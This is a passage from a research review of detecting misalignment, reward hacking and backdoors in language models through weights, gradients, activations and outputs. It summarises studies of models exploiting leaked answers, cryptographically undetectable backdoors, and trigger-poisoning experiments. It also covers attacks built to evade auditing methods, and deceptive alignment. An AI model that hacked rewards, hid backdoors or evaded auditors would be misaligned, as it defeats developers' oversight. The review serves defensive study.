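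It isn't clear how accurate these estimates are for large language models. Lau and colleagues checked theirs on simplified networks with up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the exact answer. No exact answer is known for a large transformer, and the estimate can depend on the size and number of the random steps. If training stopped short of a minimum, the random steps can reach weights with a lower loss than the trained ones. The estimate may then be negative, which is impossible for the true LLC.

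Such errors matter less if a developer only wants to know when the estimate changes. But according to Barez and colleagues, researchers have so far matched these changes to known events only after training, and nobody has used the LLC to predict one. Estimating the LLC for individual heads also takes a lot of computation and has worked only on toy models.

### The onset of emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can also appear suddenly during training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad advice and studied when they became broadly misaligned. To make the change easy to follow, they used a rank-1 adapter, which adds only one direction to the model's activations.

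Over a short stretch of training, that direction turned sharply, and the gradient's size peaked at about the same time. When the researchers amplified the adapters from successive checkpoints, misaligned answers also became much more common around that point. A developer who looked only at the training loss could have missed this change, because the loss measures how well the model learns the bad advice, not how it answers other questions.

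The gradient peak would be a convenient alarm because training software often already records the size of the gradient. But a peak shows only that the model is changing quickly, which may also happen when it learns something useful. To set an alarm, a developer would need to know how often harmless fine-tunes produce similar peaks. The signal may also be harder to see in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns many things at once and no adapter learns only the misalignment.

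### Reward hacking in the gradients

Reinforcement learning creates another problem, called reward hacking, in which a model can earn high rewards without doing what the developer wanted. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The trained model got 67.9% of problems right with the leaked answer, but only 5.7% when it also had to get them right with a false number. A model trained without the leaks scored 48.4%.

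The written reasoning didn't always show the cheating, since the model could use the leaked answer and still produce a plausible solution. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a gradient for each reply, which describes how training on that reply would change small adapters in the five layers where the activations change most. They compressed each gradient to a shorter list of numbers, called the reply's fingerprint, and scaled every fingerprint to the same length.

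An algorithm then divided the fingerprints into two groups. A language model, standing in for a human expert, read 16 replies from each group and decided which group contained the hacks. If d₁ is the squared distance from a reply's fingerprint to the centre of the hacking group and d₂ is the squared distance to the centre of the other, the reply's score is

S = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

A reply with distances of 0.2 and 1.2 gets a score of 0.73, so it is probably a hack.

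The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged replies that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. On programming problems with leaked answers, the fingerprints scored around 80%. TRACE, which tests how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 60%, and a language model reading the reasoning scored about 10%. On the mathematics problems, the fingerprints detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, before it became dominant around step 20 of training. Grouping replies by their activations instead of by their gradients worked less well at most checkpoints, so the gradients seem to add useful information here.

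An F1 of 80% means much less when hacking is common, because if two thirds of the replies are hacks, flagging every reply gives the same score. The fingerprints also stopped working well once hacking exceeded 90%, because the algorithm tends to split the replies into two groups of more equal size. The method is therefore more useful for catching hacking early than for auditing a finished model.

A third test used multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn the reward by guessing. The gradient fingerprints again scored about 80%, compared with 40% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reading the reasoning. But the correct labels came from GPT-5, which also read the reasoning, so the result shows that gradients can outperform a weaker model reading the text, but not that the text lacked the evidence.

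### Using the signal to repair a run

Wang and colleagues also used the fingerprints to correct the model during training. They stopped training before hacking became dominant, collected replies with correct answers, removed the suspected hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy counting only correct answers that didn't depend on the leak, except for the logic questions, where it gives ordinary test accuracy.

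| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued without intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random correct replies | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE filter | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned after fingerprint filter | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

The fingerprints gave the best result on every task. On mathematics, however, stopping early raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, while the filtering and fine-tuning added less than seven. A developer would therefore benefit most from knowing when to stop, and a reliable estimate of how common hacking has become may be more useful for that than a score for each reply.

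Developers who discover reward hacking late can use saved checkpoints to find when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that did this for models trained to satisfy written marking criteria. In three successful cases, the agent identified a suspicious pattern, such as a stock phrase, and measured how common it was at widely spaced checkpoints. It then examined more checkpoints around the point where the pattern began to spread. An audit that skips checkpoints from this period can still detect the hacking, because it is often widespread in the final model's outputs, but can't date it reliably. The successful cases mostly involved patterns visible in the text, and subtler hacks might need a different approach.

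*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) presents a method that tries to block reward hacking before the model learns it. Before accepting a new experience as training data, the method runs several trial updates to forecast how it would change the model's behaviour. It then evaluates the change using the model's current values and rejects the experience if the change looks harmful. With too few trial updates, the model still learned to hack, but more slowly. The method worked in a simple box-moving task, even when it used a learned simulation of the task. But it depends on the current values being sound, so it can't be expected to catch a hack that those values already favour. The trial updates would also take a lot of computation for a large language model.

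### Forecasts made before the behaviour appears

Developers would also like a warning before the first hacks appear. Experiments on small networks trained to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, suggest this is possible. These networks memorise the training examples quickly, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly do well on them. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that the circuit for the general rule grows steadily during the long period when the network seems to make no progress.

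However, they worked out how to measure the circuit by studying the finished network, then applied the measure to earlier checkpoints. A developer can't build an alarm this way for an ability no model has yet acquired. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warnings from a model's internals has this problem.

Some forecasts don't require an understanding of the mechanism. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task makes the relevant ability appear in weaker models. By measuring how this effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation. To use this method, a developer has to name the ability and have training data for it.

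Abahana and colleagues (2026), as described by Barez and colleagues, studied reward hacking by comparing successive checkpoints during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They counted a checkpoint as hacking if its reward rose while the quality of its answers fell by an outside measure. A predictor using signals such as the variety of the answers, the reward model's uncertainty and how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point predicted future hacking with an AUC of 0.82. This is well above chance, and the signals are easy to collect, but a detector with this AUC will usually either miss many cases or raise many false alarms, so it is not accurate enough for a developer to use it to stop a run automatically.

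Other forecasts use activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) flags harmful data before fine-tuning begins, much as Kowal and colleagues' activation filter does. During fine-tuning, the movement of activations along a trait's direction also closely tracked changes in the model's personality. These measurements give developers time to change the data, but only for traits they thought to measure.

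Researchers can also forecast rare behaviour from a model's outputs alone. Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to produce harmful replies to a small sample of prompts, then used the highest probabilities to predict the risk across up to 1,000 times as many prompts. The method applies to a model that already has a tendency to behave this way, so it can't predict when in training the tendency will appear. Because it needs only outputs, it is a natural baseline for forecasts that use weights or gradients.

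A forecast that succeeds on one training run may fail on the next. Models trained from different random seeds usually acquire abilities at similar stages, but a few runs differ substantially. Barez and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which signal to watch, what range is acceptable, and what to do if the signal leaves that range. After intervening, the developer would keep checking that the unwanted behaviour didn't return. Researchers have tested individual steps of this procedure, but nobody has published a system that carries out all of them on a large model.

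## What weights cannot show, and whether they add to running the model

Few outsiders see the training records that these forecasts need. The rest have at best the finished weights, and there is a simple argument that these should be enough. The weights determine a model's output for every possible input, so anyone who could read them perfectly would know everything the model might do without running it.

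The premise is true, but the argument leaves out what surrounds the model, how much computation reading the weights would take, and whether the patterns people can find in them cause the behaviour they care about.

### Behaviour that isn't in the file

A deployed model's behaviour also depends on its prompts, the documents it opens, the tools it calls and the other systems it interacts with. If a model follows instructions in any file it reads, a malicious file can make it do something harmful. The weights contain the model's general tendency to follow instructions, but not the specific instructions in that file.

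An attacker could exploit this deliberately. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) mentions a backdoor in which the model sends messages to an outside server that checks for the attacker's signature. Someone who understood every weight could see that the model relies on the server, but couldn't predict which messages the server would approve. Kaneko leaves such backdoors out of the analysis and treats them as a problem of controlling the model's network connections, which seems right.

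Weights also can't show whether a behaviour was intended. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with functions that output 1 for a single password and 0 for everything else. If an attacker swaps one password for another, the result looks exactly like an untouched function that always had the second password, so no amount of computation can detect the tampering. The examiner needs something to compare the function with, which is why WeightWatch and Khilar's trigger search both start from the base model.

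A more sceptical view is that weights are the wrong thing to study on their own. The same matrix processes French poetry and Python code, and a large weight may connect two features that never occur together, because features interfere with each other. On this view, the natural unit to study is a set of weights together with a group of inputs on which those weights do a single job. Researchers should group inputs by how the network itself treats them, perhaps by checking whether training on one input changes the model's answer to another, rather than by human categories such as "algebra".

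A lot of the evidence fits this view. VPD had to run the model on text to find where to divide its weights, and Khilar had to run the base model to find how each token is represented when it reaches a matrix. But this does not show that reading weights is hopeless, because in both cases a modest amount of ordinary text supplied enough context to make the weights informative.

### What "undetectable" means

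An answer can be in the weights and still take too long to extract. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

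They define two ways the bank might fail to notice a backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm, even given the architecture and all the weights, can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

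The black-box construction works for any model. It adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one, so the bank could study the checking procedure in full without being able to write an input that passes. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

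The white-box constructions cover much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In the version for ReLU networks, the weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Finding such a direction is called sparse PCA, and researchers believe it is infeasible for suitable sizes. The other version uses random Fourier features, which pass random combinations of the inputs through a cosine. It relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions).

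These proofs apply to every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet. If some statistic of the singular values could reliably expose the backdoor, computing it would solve a problem that cryptographers think is intractable. But the proofs assume that such problems are hard, and they concern only backdoors designed to be undetectable, so they don't imply that a typical backdoor is hard to find.

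### From one layer to deep networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box result applies only to a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, so the examiner knows exactly what a network without a backdoor looks like. In a deep network, the hidden signal also has to pass through later layers. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues have since extended this kind of undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers.

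*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that an attacker who can obfuscate a language model can also plant an undetectable backdoor in it. The attack uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use in practice, so for now the attack is possible only in principle.

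An even stronger result comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They consider a large class of deep feedforward networks and show that the backdoored and honest versions can be close in total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the distance is d and half the networks are backdoored, the best possible test is right with probability

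(1 + d) / 2

With d = 0.02, that is 51%, even for an examiner with unlimited computing power.

This backdoor leaves no evidence in the weights because it consists of knowledge that the trainer kept. The trainer has a way to find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. Honestly trained networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, so such inputs must almost always exist for them too, but finding them without the trainer's knowledge is infeasible. By contrast, training a model to leak data when given a password changes the function the model computes.

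### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues study an easier task, in which the defender has both the model and a particular input and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger and can change the model's answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of being right is roughly

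1 − constant × Dε

or 50% if that is higher. D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class of models can assign every possible combination of answers.

The defence behind this formula doesn't use the weights. The defender trains several new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers, then takes a majority vote of their outputs on the input being checked. The samples probably don't include the trigger, so the new models learn the normal behaviour, and a disagreement with the suspect model is a warning sign. The guarantee is of little use for a large language model, though. If D is in the billions, it covers only backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in billions, and training all the new models would take an enormous amount of compute.

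Reading the mechanism can be much faster. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one that is 20 or more tests deep. A backdoor that affects almost no inputs needs a deep end point, either in the original tree or in the altered one. The defender can therefore count the tests applied to an input, which takes a single run.

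Christiano and colleagues also describe a logical formula that defeats the obvious version of this check. On random inputs, every part of the formula regularly receives every combination of values, so none of it looks like a rarely used trigger detector. A simpler formula for the same function has a part that almost never switches on. So whether a mechanism is visible can depend on how the function is written. They also prove that no efficient defence works for circuits in general, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool exist.

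Their real concern is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but they find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a developer has access to the training process and data as well as the finished model. In their construction, one extra piece of information from the time of installation would make the trigger easy to find, which is a good argument for keeping training records.

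### Backdoors that training had to learn

The attackers in these proofs build the weights themselves or tamper with the randomness of training. Most published attacks on language models only poison the training data, and Kaneko argues that poisoning alone can't hide a trigger cryptographically.

Suppose a secret rule decides which prompts are triggers, and an attacker uses it only to label the training examples. If the trained model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other prompts, it must have learned the rule from those examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples could learn it too by running the same training. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

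Kaneko tested this with prompts made of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. A prompt is a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where the x values are the numbers in the prompt, the w values are the attacker's secret, and "mod 1024" means the remainder after dividing by 1,024. In the easy version, one w is 1 and the rest are 0, so only one secret position matters. In the hard version, all 16 are random. A smaller case shows why that is difficult. With a modulus of 8, a threshold of 4 and secret weights (3, 2), the prompt (1, 3) gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 1 and isn't a trigger. The prompt (2, 3) gives 12, which leaves 4 and is one. Nearby prompts get unrelated answers.

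Four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, were trained on 10,000 triggers and 10,000 non-triggers. With the easy rule, the backdoored models classified new prompts correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the auditor's reconstructions were right 85% to 93% of the time. With the hard rule, both accuracies were about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

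The auditor needs examples of triggers but usually has none, and Kaneko acknowledges that getting them is the remaining barrier. In another experiment, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained all of several secret strings. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion tool to propose likely prompts and labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

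This is good news about poisoned models, but it isn't evidence that anyone can read a trigger from weights. The auditor in Kaneko's proof never looks at the suspect model's weights, and in the experiment that started without the rule, the labels came from running the model. Khilar presents the weight-based trigger search as an example of Kaneko's principle, and the two are compatible. But Khilar used no triggered examples, so the proof doesn't explain why the search worked.

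The principle is even less reassuring about harmful behaviour that nobody planted. Ordinary training produced the behaviour, so some learning procedure can evidently reproduce it, but nobody has a rule for labelling the examples. Christiano and colleagues also find defences based on learning unsatisfying here, because if learning produced a deceptive model the first time, a fresh model trained in a similar way might become deceptive too.

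### A readable trace may not be the cause

A pattern that reliably identifies a trigger may not be what makes the trigger work, since Khilar's backdoor survived when the scanned weights were returned to their base values. One likely reason is redundancy. If two layers can each set off a behaviour on their own, both contain a trace of it, but repairing only one does not stop it. In a 32-layer model, Khilar found that no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were.

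Khilar compares this with a 2023 study of factual knowledge by Hase and colleagues. A standard way to locate a fact in a language model is to corrupt the prompt, restore the original activations one layer at a time, and see which layers bring back the right answer. This shows where information passes through the model, but Hase and colleagues found it was a poor guide to which layers to edit to change the fact.

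Some traces have nothing to do with the bad behaviour. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with five different backdoors and ranked every token by how closely its activations matched the directions that fine-tuning had made the early layers respond to. For three of the five backdoors, a word from the trigger came first or second out of 72,558. The trigger also ranked high in control models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with only normal answers, so a high rank does not by itself reveal a backdoor.

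The ranking therefore shows which words the fine-tune learned to recognise, but an auditor still has to type each candidate into the model to see its effect. Few weight-based methods have been tested with a control this strict. Khilar's decoy phrases, which appeared in training with correct answers, are a partial equivalent and make the same explanation less likely for Khilar's results.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

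Researchers have usually tested each method on their own models with their own measure of success, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether weights are more useful than activations or outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three kinds of method on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B and scored them the same way.

Their weight method finds the same kind of directions as WeightWatch but translates them into tokens instead of using them to monitor conversations, so it can work without triggered prompts.

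The activation method comes from Minder and colleagues (2025). They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, especially over the first few tokens, and that the average shift often reveals what the fine-tuning was about. Adding this shift to the model's activations also pushes its replies towards the fine-tuning topic. But their models had learned behaviours that needed no trigger, such as false facts and forbidden words, so it was unclear how well the method would find a behaviour that appears only when triggered.

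The output method, Diff Mining, is the simplest. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and finds the tokens that the fine-tuned model most often makes more likely.

### Translating a direction from the middle of a model

The weight and activation methods both produce directions in the residual stream. The usual way to turn these into tokens, called the logit lens, applies the output matrix U directly and ignores the later layers. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what the later layers do:

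token scores = U · norm(Ju)

Here u is the direction and norm is the model's final rescaling step. J is a matrix of derivatives, averaged over ordinary text, that describes how a small change at this layer affects the final layer.

For example, suppose a model's final layer represents "sofa" as (1, 0) and "whale" as (0, 1), and the layers after a certain middle layer turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). A fine-tune that writes (1, 0) in that middle layer will make the model talk about whales. The logit lens would translate the direction as "sofa", while the J-lens would correctly translate it as "whale".

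A refined version, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts activations into eight groups, averages the derivatives within each group, and combines the averages so that the lens does well on test questions. For example, when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should reveal "heart" as the unstated intermediate step. The lens needs fitting only once for each base model and never requires running the suspect model. But fitting it requires running the base model on text, so even this way of reading weights depends on activations for context.

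### Each method has its own blind spots

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of the five backdoors in two ways, which gave six models. They also made a second version of each model, designed to evade methods that use activations or outputs, for a total of 12 settings. The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12. In the other setting, a model trained to be negative about Elon Musk, the highest-ranked such word came 20th.

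The table gives the results for a model that mentions whales when it sees a secret string. Each number is the best rank of a whale-related word, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden on ordinary text | Hidden units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
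| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary backdoor, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method. The model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but it gave the word a slightly higher probability in ordinary text. Diff Mining detected this increase, which an examiner who only read replies would have missed.

In the second column, training penalised the model for giving whale-related words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. This hid the backdoor from the activation and output methods but not from the weight method. The test is somewhat unfair to the methods that failed, because the attacker penalised the same words the researchers used for scoring. Other words connected with the behaviour might still have revealed the backdoor.

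The last two columns show attacks on the weight method. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units makes the weight difference look like noise, much as Zhong and Raghunathan had warned. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream leaves the matrices the method examines unchanged. The other methods still found both backdoors easily. An attacker could presumably combine these attacks with the penalty on ordinary text, but Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test whether any method would still find the backdoor then.

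Examining the weights revealed backdoors that comparing outputs missed, but it is less certain how useful this is in practice. All the results come from one four-billion-parameter model, with one training run per backdoor, and backdoored examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. As with WeightWatch, a few poisoned examples in a large commercial fine-tune could be much harder to find.

The score also depends on knowing which word to look for. An auditor who didn't know the word would see a list containing "whale" alongside "the" and "for", and have to decide whether it meant anything. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss marine biology would probably produce a similar list. One version of a model backdoored to stop refusing requests when given a secret word ranked refusal-related words no higher than the control did.

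### Tests with human and AI auditors

A better way to judge these methods is to give them to investigators and see whether they help. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

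This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't isolate the value of the weights. The successful teams combined features from activations with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Reading the training data is a direct way to learn what a model was taught, and an auditor who has that data may learn little more from a weight difference. There were only four teams, so differences in skill could also explain some of the result.

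AuditBench gives a more controlled comparison because the same AI agent investigates every model with different tools. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, a tool that only ran the model did better than every existing tool that used the model's internals. Only their introspection adapter beat it, and using the adapter requires both access to the weights and running the model. So access to the weights helped, mainly by allowing the researchers to build a better way to question the model.

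Tests like these may still understate the value of internal methods, because researchers can only score behaviours they planted. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures aren't robust to failures such as deceptive alignment. Internal methods would be most valuable for a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. But this is at least as much a reason to study activations as weights, and nobody has shown that studying either would catch such a model if nobody had planted the behaviour.

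### What developers and outside auditors can use

Simple methods are hard to beat, even with full access to a model. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a comparison in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They also give a real example of a developer using internal evidence, in which Anthropic analyzed activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. The auditors could run the model freely, so the example doesn't show that reading weights alone is useful to a developer.

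Developers also have the least need to infer a model's history from its weights, because they know the base model and can search the training data, compare checkpoints, or retrain without a suspicious set of examples. A weight difference is still a useful check when they have bought data or suspect that an employee tampered with a training run, because they may not know what to search for.

People who download open models have more to gain from weight methods, because they often can't get the training data and may be unwilling to run a suspicious model before checking it. These methods suit them best when the base model is public and the fine-tune is narrow. They can then run the model in isolation to test whatever they find in the weights.

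The developer of a closed model could let auditors compare outputs without handing over the weights, but Diff Mining needs scores for the whole vocabulary from both the base and the fine-tuned model, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide. The developer could instead run an auditor's weight analysis on its own computers, although the auditor would need some assurance that the developer had analysed the model it deploys.

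The undetectability proofs are a reason to check the training process as well as the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a company ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. The client would have to supply the random numbers used in training or generate them jointly with the company, because the company could plant a backdoor just by tampering with them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The method also works only if the client can specify the algorithm in advance, which a bank buying expertise from an AI company usually can't.
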